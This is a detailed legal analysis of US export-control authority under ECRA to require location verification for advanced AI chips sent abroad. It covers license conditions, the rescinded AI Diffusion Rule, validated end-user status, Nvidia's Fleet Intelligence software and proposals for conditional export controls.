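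Congress didn't specify how Commerce must verify anything, so the difference between an in-person inspection and an automatic check is a weak basis for an objection. Section 4820 requires Commerce to revise reporting requirements periodically "in the light of developments in the field of information technology". It also requires Commerce to keep the cost of reporting as low as effective enforcement allows, which favors a cheap automatic check over a visit.

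A better objection is that BIS can regulate events, such as exporting a server or selling it to someone else, but not mere ownership. Once the server has lawfully arrived and is running as planned, its owner may be a foreign company located abroad that has never applied to BIS for anything. It is unclear what would give BIS the power to make that company do something every month.

Section 4819 forbids anyone to store or use an exported item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. An owner can therefore violate the act without moving the server. But this prohibition applies only once there has been a violation, so it requires nothing of an owner who knows of none.

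The November 2026 rule goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license when a data center that already has its chips starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even though the chips keep the same owner and stay in the same racks. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the license. BIS evidently treats the new use as an in-country transfer, which is bold but defensible, since that term covers a change of end use.

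Even so, the rule depends on something changing. BIS treated data centers that were already serving Chinese companies differently, giving them 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". It did not say that continuing as before would itself be a violation. BIS may have doubted that it could punish an owner who had transferred nothing, or it may have thought that losing access to new chips was a stronger threat. Either way, a company resisting a standing duty to prove location would probably quote this passage.

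Opponents could also cite the wording of paragraph 7. It allows measures for compliance with "the export controls established under this subchapter", so a measure has to serve a control that already exists. If a German company can buy AI chips without a license, opponents could argue that BIS has not restricted the sale and the company therefore has no export control to comply with.

BIS could probably require a German company to verify the location of its chips, at least if it asks only for information. The company needs a license to send the chips on to China, even if the original sale to Germany didn't need one. BIS already requires exporters to keep records of lawful shipments for the same reason. But this reasoning has no clear limit. If a compliance measure is anything that makes a violation easier to detect, BIS could order the owner of any controlled item, anywhere in the world, to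 do almost anything that would help detect one.

Paragraph 16, the catch-all, raises the same worry. *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* concerned a company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged human rights abuses, and the federal appeals court in Washington read the paragraph very broadly. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, argues that this reading is wrong and that ECRA is not "a blank check" for controls without a real security purpose. It mainly criticizes rules that can cover robot vacuums and old laptops because of the machines that made their parts. Controls on AI chips are easier for the government to defend, because BIS bases them on the chips' own computing performance, which it considers dangerous in the wrong hands.

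A careful drafter would still rely on paragraphs 5, 7 and 8 and use the catch-all only as a fallback. BIS's reading will matter a lot in practice, because ECRA exempts most of the agency's decisions from ordinary judicial review.

### Evidence, activation and redesign

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what BIS would require. ECRA gives BIS strong authority to require evidence, fairly strong authority to require switching on an existing function, and weak authority to require a new design.

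A rule requiring evidence of location would make a company show BIS where its chips are but let it choose the method, whether a signed statement, an inspection or a timing check. This is a demand for information, which paragraph 8 and section 4820 both expressly allow. BIS could also make it a condition of an export license. The remaining doubt is whether the wording covers foreign owners who hold no license and have promised BIS nothing and, equally, whether BIS could enforce the demand against them.

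Under section 4819, even a simple signed statement to Commerce counts as "continuing in effect". Anyone who has made one in connection with a license must notify the department in writing if they learn something that would show a reasonably prudent person that an important fact has changed. A data center that certified that its chips were in Malaysia would therefore have to report that they had left. A smuggler won't report this, but prosecutors could charge the failure to report without having to prove who moved the chips.

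ECRA also partly addresses the concern that a database of chip locations would be a target for theft. Section 4820 requires Commerce to keep reports of those locations from the public unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. This keeps competitors from obtaining the data through a records request, but it does not protect the data from hackers.

Under one approach, BIS would require exporters to ship chips with the built-in timing check enabled, and require owners to leave it running. The phrase "measures for compliance" easily covers this. The requirement would be almost as legally secure as a demand for evidence if it were a license condition, because the applicant can decline the license. It would be more open to legal challenge as a general rule because it has to bind two parties. Nvidia can supply the software, but only the owner can install it and keep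 the chip connected.

The meaning of "already in the chip" is also open to dispute. Supporters of the timing check say it needs only a software update that uses existing security features. A chipmaker might reply that software nobody has written yet is not an existing function. BIS would have a stronger case if it required something a company already offers, such as Nvidia's optional Fleet Intelligence software.

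**A redesign** would mean new hardware, such as a chip with stronger protection for its secret key. Congress gave Commerce power over the export of chips, not over how companies build them, and nothing in ECRA would let BIS regulate a chip sold within the United States. An order to redesign every chip would therefore have very little support in the statute's text.

BIS could get much of the same result indirectly by requiring an export license for chips that lack a location feature and waiving it for chips that have one. It already uses chips' technical properties to decide which ones need a license, and Nvidia designs chips with those limits in mind. The rule would not order companies to redesign their chips, and they could keep selling chips without the feature in the United States. Its legal strength is that it would look like an ordinary export control.

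A requirement for new hardware would still have to satisfy section 4811. If a software check can show that a chip is not in China, BIS would have trouble justifying the new hardware as necessary. It would also be restricting today's products until better ones exist, harming the competitiveness that Congress told it to protect. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that ECRA lets BIS set conditions for export licenses. But he would limit blanket requirements to well-understood methods that use functions chips already have, because other security features may need years of research. His reasons are about policy, but they would help a company argue that BIS had gone further than necessary.

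### The ENFORCE Act

Congress considered but did not pass the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill meant to fill a gap in ECRA by letting BIS control exports of powerful AI systems. According to a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary, BIS could already stop exports of the most advanced chips but lacked "clear legal authority to control the transfer of the AI systems themselves".

The sponsors thought the gap was in the kinds of things BIS could control. An AI system may be a file, or a service that a customer uses over the internet without receiving anything. A chip is a physical object that BIS has controlled for years, and the sponsors took that power for granted. Requiring location verification for chips wouldn't extend ECRA to a new kind of thing.

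Nvidia's lawyers could use the same summary to argue that BIS's existing authority is narrower. The bill would also have let BIS require American AI companies to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military, so its sponsors evidently thought BIS needed express permission to regulate companies' conduct. An order to build security features into chips looks more like that kind of regulation than like an ordinary export license, though an order to report where exported chips are does not.

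The executive branch has relied on ECRA to control AI models without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the act as authority for its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which covered model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training. In June 2026 the government relied on the act again to restrict foreigners' access to an American AI model hosted online. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it is unsettled whether the act applies to such access.

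Remote access to chips is a similar case. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would amend ECRA to cover foreigners who use controlled chips through the cloud. The House passed it, which suggests that many members thought the existing act was inadequate. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, using its established power over shipments and transfers to data centers. So a bill that would grant a power is weak evidence that BIS lacks it, and no evidence that BIS will refrain from acting.

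### Other statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. It once kept American export controls in force for years after an earlier statute had lapsed, so it is a viable alternative. But unlike ECRA, it has no provisions written for export licensing, and it now looks riskier as a basis for anything new. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The decision shows that the Court is willing to read the act's general words narrowly, though the case did not concern export licenses.

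The Commerce Department's rules on the information technology supply chain let it block or restrict deals that bring technology from foreign adversaries into the United States, such as the purchase of a Chinese router for use in Texas. They don't address American chips in other countries, such as Malaysia.

The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing American industry to meet defense needs, but it also lets the government collect information from companies. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks it among the more promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI. The government might use it to ask Nvidia where its customers are. It would be of little use against a foreign reseller, and it doesn't let BIS withhold an export license if a company fails to answer.

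## Location checks as a condition of an individual export license

BIS could require location verification without a new regulation by making it a condition of an export license. The exporter would have a strong reason to agree, because it can't lawfully export the chips without the license. Suppose an American server maker wants to send 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, in 1,250 servers, to a Malaysian company's data center near Kuala Lumpur. Since November 19, 2026, such a sale has needed a license because the buyer is not a US-based company.

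### From application to license

The server maker applies through BIS's online system. It names the chips, their quantity and value, what the buyer will use them for, and everyone involved in the sale. BIS estimates that the standard form takes about half an hour, but the supporting documents for a sale this large would take much longer. The exporter can attach a letter of explanation, which would be a good place to offer a plan for location checks.

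Part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews a license application. BIS considers how reliable each party is and any intelligence about them. It can also ask US officials to check the buyer before it decides. If the buyer or the Malaysian government prevents that check, BIS takes this into account. BIS must act on the application or refer it to other departments within nine days of registering it.

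The State, Defense and Energy Departments may review any license application. State and Defense would matter most here because both deal with goods controlled for regional stability, which include advanced chips. Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation and can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain kinds of application. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department doesn't respond within that time, BIS assumes it has no objection.

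An agency outside Commerce could therefore demand location checks. If Defense wanted them and BIS didn't, the application would go to an interagency committee, whose chair would decide. Defense could appeal to a higher committee that decides by majority vote, then to a board chaired by the commerce secretary, and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain pauses.

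BIS can use one of those pauses to negotiate. When it intends to deny a license, it must tell the exporter which changes or restrictions, if any, would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond, and BIS can stop the clock while the exporter seeks the foreign parties' agreement. BIS could write that it will deny the license unless the data center accepts location checks, and the Malaysian company would have to decide whether to accept those terms.

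### What the condition could say

The terms below are illustrative and don't come from any actual license.

| Question | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| What happens at the start? | The exporter gives BIS every chip's serial number before shipment. Each chip must pass a check within 14 days of arrival. |
| Who runs the checks? | A verifier that BIS has approved and that has no financial tie to the data center. The data center keeps the chips connected and the software running. |
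| How often? | The verifier tries every chip once a day, at a random time. Each chip must pass at least once a week. |
| What counts as a pass? | A signed reply that reaches a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. |
| What if the network fails? | The data center tells the exporter within 24 hours. Every chip must pass within 72 hours of reconnection, and no outage may last more than 14 days. |
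| What about broken chips? | The data center records the serial number and keeps the chip on site or returns it to the manufacturer. |
| What does BIS receive? | A summary from the exporter every quarter, and a report within three working days on any chip that has gone 14 days without passing and that the data center can't account for. |
| What if a chip stays silent? | The data center has 48 hours to show it to an inspector or deliver it to the US embassy. If it fails, the exporter stops further deliveries and BIS may suspend the license. |
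| How long does this last? | Five years from delivery, even if the license expires sooner. |

A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost twice that far from Singapore, so the limit leaves plenty of room for error. Each chip needs to pass only once a week because congestion may delay some replies.

A chip on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore, would also pass this limit, although the license covers only Malaysia. BIS could add a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and require a reply within 2 milliseconds, which would put the chip within 200 kilometers of that landmark. That would rule out Singapore and Batam but not a strip of the Sumatran coast. Greater precision may not be very useful, since part 750 lets a buyer change its address within the same country without a replacement license.

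The reporting terms have to allow for ordinary breakdowns. If 1 percent of the 10,000 chips were out for repair in a given week, 100 would fail to reply, so the terms have the exporter investigate before reporting any to BIS. The outage allowance also gives an owner less opportunity to divert chips than it might seem, because chips sent to Shenzhen during a two-week outage would still have to reply from Malaysia when it ended.

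BIS would have the most leverage before the last server shipped. It could therefore divide the order into four deliveries of 2,500 chips and allow each delivery only after the previous one had passed its checks. This would slow the sale by some weeks, but it would limit the number of chips lost if the buyer turned out to be a front company.

The useful part of a location condition is the duty to prove where the chips are. Merely telling the buyer to keep them in Malaysia would add almost nothing, because the EAR already prohibit reexporting goods without permission. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Can you provide some examples of conditions that were included on licenses*, in December 2014 the agency stopped routinely including conditions that repeated the EAR, such as that prohibition.

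### Whom it binds, and what follows a breach

The exporter holds the license and is responsible for all its terms, except those directed at someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its *Standard License Condition FAQs* that every license includes wording about this duty. BIS can also require the exporter to collect signed acknowledgments. It should do so for location checks, because a Malaysian company that has signed an acknowledgment can't easily claim that it didn't know about the condition.

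If BIS imposed the whole duty on the Malaysian company, the exception for terms directed at others might relieve the American exporter of responsibility, which is the party BIS can most easily fine. The illustrative terms therefore split the duty, requiring the data center to keep the chips responding to location checks and the exporter to report the results and stop deliveries if something goes wrong.

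Nvidia might not be a party to the license. If a server maker sells the machines, a condition in its license doesn't oblige Nvidia to write or maintain the location-check software. The server maker would have to arrange that by contract before promising BIS the checks.

A location condition would make a violation much easier to prove, because failing to present a chip for inspection after it stopped reporting its location would itself be an offense, wherever the chip had gone.

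BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, and it can order the return of a shipment already on its way. Neither power brings back servers that have been delivered. If the 10,000 chips cost $400 million, the maximum civil fine would be twice that, but a shell company would never pay it. A lie in the application, however, makes the license void from the day BIS issued it, so the exporter can't rely on it for any shipment, including those that have already arrived.

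The condition could also end early, because under part 750 license conditions stop applying once the goods no longer need a license. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips, and a former BIS official thought this might persuade Washington to exempt the country from upcoming rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). BIS did the opposite in November 2026, but if it later exempted Malaysia, the data center could stop the checks, even with years left on the agreed term. It would still need a license to send the chips to China.

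### The January 2026 terms for China

BIS has already attached demanding technical terms to chip licenses. Its January 2026 policy for China and Macau covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The performance score combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but newer Nvidia chips such as the B200 don't.

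Before January, BIS presumed that it would deny these applications. It now considers them case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- the amount sent to China and Macau won't exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States
- no military user or other prohibited party will get the chips or remote access to them
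- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before export

The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The laboratory can test a sample of its choosing from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which gives it more control over the laboratory than it normally has over an exporter's contractor. BIS could use the same arrangement for companies that run location checks.

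Some of the terms continue long after delivery. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on model weights produced on them to users not disclosed in the license, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agrees. That is more intrusive than asking where the chips are. In a BIS press release, Kessler, the head of the agency, described the policy as allowing sales "under controlled conditions".

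The Bureau of Industry and Security did not include a location check among these terms, but it reserved the right to confirm the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", which is broad enough to include one. A check would be worthwhile because a description of a building's locks is of little use if nobody has confirmed that the building holds the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the two buyers had empty offices and unknown addresses.

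But the timing method would be much harder to use in China than in Malaysia. The chips are allowed to be in China, so BIS would need to distinguish an approved data center from a military laboratory across town. That would require landmarks very close to the site, and the Chinese government has already summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking. The January policy is a good precedent for imposing technical terms, but China would be a poor place to introduce location checks first.

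Satellites provide an older precedent for monitoring abroad. Part 750 requires a company that sends a satellite overseas for launch to arrange for the Defense Department to monitor all launch activities. People do that monitoring, and it lasts only as long as the launch campaign, whereas a data center runs for years. Still, the executive branch has long required exporters to accept American monitoring at a foreign site as a condition of export.

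### Gulf licenses and Nvidia's own requirement

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but didn't specify them in its announcement.

Those requirements could include location checks. ECRA generally keeps license applications and decisions confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS has required such checks in a license for the Gulf or anywhere else. The published terms for China show only that BIS did not make location checks a standard requirement there.

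Nvidia has gone further than the published terms. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (often called neoclouds) must use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data center chips and lets customers prove their identity and location (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The records are also used in BIS audits. Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that its best chips had reached China.

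This makes a license condition much more practical. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), and a customer near Kuala Lumpur that rents out its chips would have to run it anyway. The software also weakens the argument that nobody has tried location checks at scale, though most of the 100,000 chips presumably belong to owners who chose to cooperate.

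Nvidia's requirement is still a company policy, which Nvidia can change at any time. A customer that switches off the software may lose its supply of chips, but it doesn't violate the EAR. BIS could make the requirement enforceable by naming the software in a license as one acceptable method. BIS would then need someone other than Nvidia to audit the results, because Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking.

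### The limits of case-by-case conditions

Confidential terms can differ from one applicant to the next. One server maker might have to report on its Malaysian customers every quarter while a competitor reports once a year, and neither would know the other's terms. Buyers who disliked location checks would look for the exporter with the lightest terms. BIS could reduce this problem by publishing a standard condition, much as it published its January terms for China.

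A condition also binds only the parties to that license. It can't apply to chips that arrived in Malaysia before a license was required, or to chips that a US-based company can still send to its own data center there without one. Even for licensed chips, a location duty could complicate ordinary transfers. Part 750 normally lets the approved buyer pass goods to other approved users named on the license, but not if the buyer has a specific duty, such as reporting, that the other user can't carry out. BIS would have to write the duty so that it passed to whoever received the servers.

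Someone at BIS must then read the reports. Daily checks on 10,000 chips would produce 3.65 million results a year, but under the illustrative terms BIS would see only four summaries and a few unexplained absences. One official could manage that alongside other work. A hundred such licenses would need a small team, and BIS expected its January policy alone to bring in 100 more applications a year.

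### The fee ban and the government's share of chip sales

ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Trump administration tested both limits in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

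Critics called the payment an illegal fee. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to it and would owe money only on actual sales, not for having BIS consider their applications. That reading of the ban is possible but unconvincing. Congress wouldn't let BIS charge even $100 to process a form, so it is unlikely to have meant to let BIS take 15 percent of the proceeds. The companies' agreement doesn't help the administration much either, since they needed the licenses.

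In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25 percent. This time the administration used a tariff to collect it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the January policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, so chips made abroad must enter the country first. Chips arriving for the required laboratory tests would presumably be subject to a 25 percent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

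The tariff does not apply to chips imported for American data centers, research or several other domestic uses, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, so it falls mainly on chips that will later leave the country. Although its form as an import tax avoids the wording of the fee ban, the tariff looks much like the payment for an export license that it replaced, and the Congressional Research Service had good reason to doubt its legality.

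Location checks don't raise the same problem if the exporter pays a private company to run them. Under the January policy, exporters already pay the testing laboratories, and BIS receives nothing. The cost is a normal expense of complying with the license.

The position would change if BIS ran the landmarks itself and billed license applicants for them. The Constitution might allow a charge that matched the cost of the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbor. But ECRA's ban has no exception for charges that only cover costs, so requiring applicants to pay for landmarks to get a license would be risky. Asking Congress to fund the landmarks would be safer for BIS.

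## Location checks in exchange for easier export approval

BIS could also keep the license requirement but exempt buyers who accept location checks. A data center near Kuala Lumpur that keeps buying American servers will need one license after another, and each application can take 90 days. It would probably agree to prove every week that its chips were still in Malaysia if that let it skip the wait, so BIS would not have to order the checks.

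In January 2025, BIS came close to offering easier export approval in exchange for location checks. Under its AI Diffusion Rule, approved foreign buyers could have bought far more chips than other buyers, and BIS would have asked applicants how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the right country. BIS abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply with it.

### Exceptions, approved buyers and approved chips

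A license exception is a standing permission to export without a license if the exporter meets stated terms. The exporter decides for itself that it qualifies, ships the goods and keeps records. BIS could make a location check one of the terms, for example by letting anyone ship up to 1,000 chips a year to a Malaysian company whose existing chips all pass a weekly timing check. It could also require advance notice, which would leave time to confirm that the buyer's chips were responding. BIS already requires 25 days' notice under an exception for certain less powerful chips bound for China.

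An exception applies when the goods ship, but location checks matter afterwards. If the buyer switches off the checks six months later, the shipment was probably still lawful. BIS could bar further shipments to that buyer, but it would have trouble punishing an exporter for what a customer did after a proper sale.

Validated end user status suits location checks better. A validated end user is a foreign buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance. BIS opened the status to data centers in October 2024 to "cultivate trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips, according to its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Exporters can ship to an approved buyer under one general authorization instead of many separate licenses, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In return, the buyer must keep records and agree to on-site reviews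 by American officials, among other terms listed by BIS.

One weak point in BIS's legal position is its power over a foreign owner that has never applied to it for anything. A validated end user has applied and made written promises, and it loses its status if it breaks them.

BIS could instead approve the chip, by certifying a model that has a working location feature and applying lighter rules to that model wherever it went. This would reward the chipmaker for building the feature, whereas validated status rewards the data center for using it. A timing check needs both the chipmaker and the data center to cooperate.

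As a weaker offer, BIS could still require a license application but review it more favorably, as it did in January 2026 for certain chips bound for China.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule offered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with several exceptions. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could mostly keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain rules, while exports to China remained blocked.

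A Malaysian company buying chips for use in Malaysia had three main ways to get them. BIS set the limits in units of processing performance, which the table converts into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Route | Limit | Who had to show what |
|---|---|---|
| License exception for small orders | About 1,700 chips per company per year | The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent the certificate to BIS |
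| Ordinary license | About 50,000 chips for the whole country from 2025 through 2027 | The exporter supplied a purchase order and met any license conditions |
| National validated end user | About 40,000 chips per company per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | The buyer went through a long application and then reported twice a year |

Under the third route, a single approved company could eventually install more than six times as many chips as all ordinary licensees in Malaysia combined, and its chips did not count against the national total.

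Applicants had to give BIS "an overview of the applicant's ability to verify" that controlled chips "have not been moved from the specific country authorized". BIS suggested using the timing check, which estimates location "from the ping times to nearby secure servers".

BIS asked only for a description of the ability to verify location. It did not require the buyer to use that ability, or specify how often to check, what would count as a pass, or who would see the results. The rule's long list of continuing duties for approved buyers did not include a location check. Tao Burga, whose proposal for conditional export controls appears on rebuilding.tech, describes access to the program as conditional on the ability to verify location. That fairly describes what BIS seems to have wanted, but an applicant with a poor answer could still have won approval.

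The question also applied only to applicants for "national" status. A company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could seek "universal" status without answering it. Universal status covered data centers almost anywhere outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. A company with that status had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another.

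Some of the continuing duties came closer to tracking the chips. Twice a year, an approved buyer had to account for its chips facility by facility, including any it had lost, moved or resold. It had to agree on a shipping security plan with its chip supplier, take an inventory when the chips arrived and report theft or loss within 30 days. These steps would have helped during the journey from port to data center, when a timing check doesn't work. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval, so BIS would have had a promise from whoever controlled the network connection.

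Counting chips had a flaw, though, because chips that a buyer reported as lost or broken no longer counted toward its limit. A buyer could therefore sell 1,000 chips to a smuggler, report them as broken and order 1,000 more. A timing check wouldn't expose this, because neither a broken chip nor a smuggled one would respond. The rule called for verifiable disposal procedures, but BIS would have needed to enforce them strictly.

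The location question would have been among the easiest parts of the application to answer. Approved data centers also had to meet a security standard the US government uses for its own sensitive systems, vet their staff, and have either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Server rooms could not have windows. If few companies had applied, these requirements would probably have deterred them more than the location question.

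### From publication to rescission

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, and they had until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security requirements. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The text remained in the regulations. The application list that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) first issued for data centers still included the location question in June 2026. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau says "has never been enforced".

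Morrison Foerster reports that the rescission removed most of the rule, including several license exceptions, but kept one for companies that make or store chips. The exception, as BIS wrote it in 2025, requires companies to be able to account for the chips that enter and leave each facility and to update their records at least every six months. So BIS already lets some companies ship chips without a license if they keep track of them, though this tracking relies on records and covers only the supply chain.

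The Diffusion Rule is good evidence that BIS believed in 2025 that it could ask foreign buyers about location checks and weigh their answers. It reveals little about the legal basis for that belief, because BIS cited ECRA's general grant of power and all sixteen of the detailed powers in section 4813 without saying which of them supported the location question. No court ruled on the program, and no buyer used it. Even a favorable ruling would have done little to establish whether BIS could make checks mandatory, because a question on an application form is much easier to defend than a duty to respond every day for years.

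According to Morrison Foerster, BIS rescinded the rule amid protests from industry and allied governments about its effects. The rescission doesn't suggest that the agency came to doubt its powers.

### The proposal for conditional export controls

Burga's 2025 proposal would have turned the question into a requirement for certain chips. He thought the small-order exception would be the weakest part of the Diffusion Rule. Each company could buy up to 1,700 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, with no national limit, and a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars.

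He proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips for buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and other places where he thought diversion was likely. The old limit of 1,700 would still apply to chips that BIS had certified as "High Security". His draft rule had two stages:

- From 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify if it let the exporter and BIS verify regularly, for example every month, that it had not gone to a prohibited destination.
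- From 10 months after publication, a chip could qualify through features that made it much less useful for prohibited work, such as an operating license that the manufacturer could revoke.

At both stages, the feature would have to resist or reveal tampering and be costly to defeat. Burga set the early date for location checks because he believes advanced chips can already perform them. His draft joins the two kinds of feature with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a chip would need both after ten months. BIS would have to settle that before chipmakers could plan for the requirement.

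A chipmaker would apply once for each chip model and would have to prove that the feature worked, perhaps by hiring outside experts to attack it. Exporters would report regularly on whether certified chips still met the terms, and immediately if they had evidence that someone was getting around those terms. BIS could then revoke the certification.

The lower limit would have been a modest obstacle to smuggling. To collect 10,000 chips in a year, a smuggler would have needed fifty shell companies instead of six. Fifty shell companies cost very little compared with the chips, which would be worth about $250 million at the same price. The greater risk would have been that somebody noticed fifty similar orders.

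Burga argued that his plan had little downside. If the certified features turned out to be easy to defeat, smugglers could get 1,700 chips per company without a license, which was no more than the existing rule allowed. That was a good argument in 2025, but it no longer holds for Malaysia. Since November 2026, most buyers there other than US-based companies have needed a license for any advanced chips. Letting each of them buy 1,700 certified chips without one would loosen the controls, so BIS should want stronger proof that a feature works before certifying it.

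The draft also has a gap, because it requires the chip to be able to show where it is but does not explicitly require the owner to keep it connected. BIS could fix this by tying future purchases to past results. A new buyer might start with 200 chips and get more only while nearly all of its earlier ones kept passing location checks. A front company could still disappear with its first 200 chips, but it would not get more.

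### Who would take the offer

Easier export approval is valuable only if ordinary approval is slow or unavailable. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it required licenses for the most advanced chips only when they were going to certain groups of countries, or to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed places. Malaysia was not in those groups, so for eighteen months a Malaysian-owned data center would have gained nothing by offering to prove where its chips were.

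The November 2026 rule gave such a buyer a reason to accept location checks, but it gave none to a German company in Germany or an American company in Malaysia, because neither needs a license in most cases. For American companies, whose exemption already depends on the exporter filing reports, BIS could add location results to those reports. For German companies, it would first have to impose a license requirement and then waive it for buyers who verify their chips' location. The Diffusion Rule had a similar structure, and the reaction to it suggests that allies would not see the waiver as a favor.

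Even where a license is necessary, the paperwork is a small part of the burden. When BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, it expected about 50 fewer license applications a year and a total saving of $950, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). That is $19 per application, which is too little to justify installing tracking software. Buyers want to avoid delay and the risk of refusal. If BIS hired enough licensing staff to decide every application within the 30 days that Congress suggested, the easier route would be less appealing.

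Under the Emirates rule, a buyer may also get the same benefit another way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the license requirement for the country but exempted its government agencies and a list of named companies. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati ones, G42 and its affiliate Core42. It attaches no location check to any of them. BIS left the address column blank for both Emirati companies.

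BIS wanted G42 and Core42 to become US companies. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide such a request, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. That review would be a convenient time to ask for location checks. But other buyers will have noticed that good relations with the US government can be enough to get approval, and those with the best connections may be the least willing to accept monitoring.

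For many of the rest, accepting would cost little, because Nvidia already requires foreign companies that rent out its chips to run Fleet Intelligence.

### Certifying a method

BIS can't offer easier export approval in exchange for location checks until it decides which methods qualify. No exporter can use the offer while BIS waits for a perfect method, but if it approves a weak one, thousands of chips may leave the country before anyone discovers the problem, and revoking the certification won't bring them back.

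Burga proposes that BIS set goals and let companies choose how to meet them, because BIS lacks the staff to write detailed specifications for features that nobody has built yet. He would allow a precise formula for timing checks, which engineers understand better. He also suggests that BIS borrow expertise from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

BIS could also use independent laboratories to test location features, as it does to test chips bound for China. Pillsbury explains that those laboratories must have no conflicts of interest and must not be controlled by companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Location features would be harder to test than a chip's performance, which is a fixed quantity that a laboratory can measure. The security of a location check depends on how clever and well funded the attacker is, so a pass would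 mean only that the testers had failed to break it.

Burga's main precedent has the same limitation. In 2016 BIS exempted data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The State Department later added a similar exemption to its arms export rules, and all the major American cloud companies now offer services that comply. This is good evidence that companies will adopt a security measure to avoid export restrictions. But encryption was a mature technology with established standards when BIS created the exemption, and location verification has no such standards yet.

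### Compared with a mandate

Offering easier export approval in exchange for location checks is legally safer than requiring the checks. An exporter that dislikes them can still apply for an ordinary license, so it would struggle to argue that BIS had forced anything on it. The offer also has value only for sales that need a license, so BIS avoids the question of whether it can impose compliance measures on sales that don't.

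Some legal risk remains. If BIS tightened the ordinary rules just to make the offer attractive, a company could challenge the tightening. BIS would have to show that the new restriction was necessary in its own right, as section 4811 requires. BIS could easily justify cutting a license-free quota in a country with known smuggling, but it would find it much harder to justify requiring licenses for exports to Germany.

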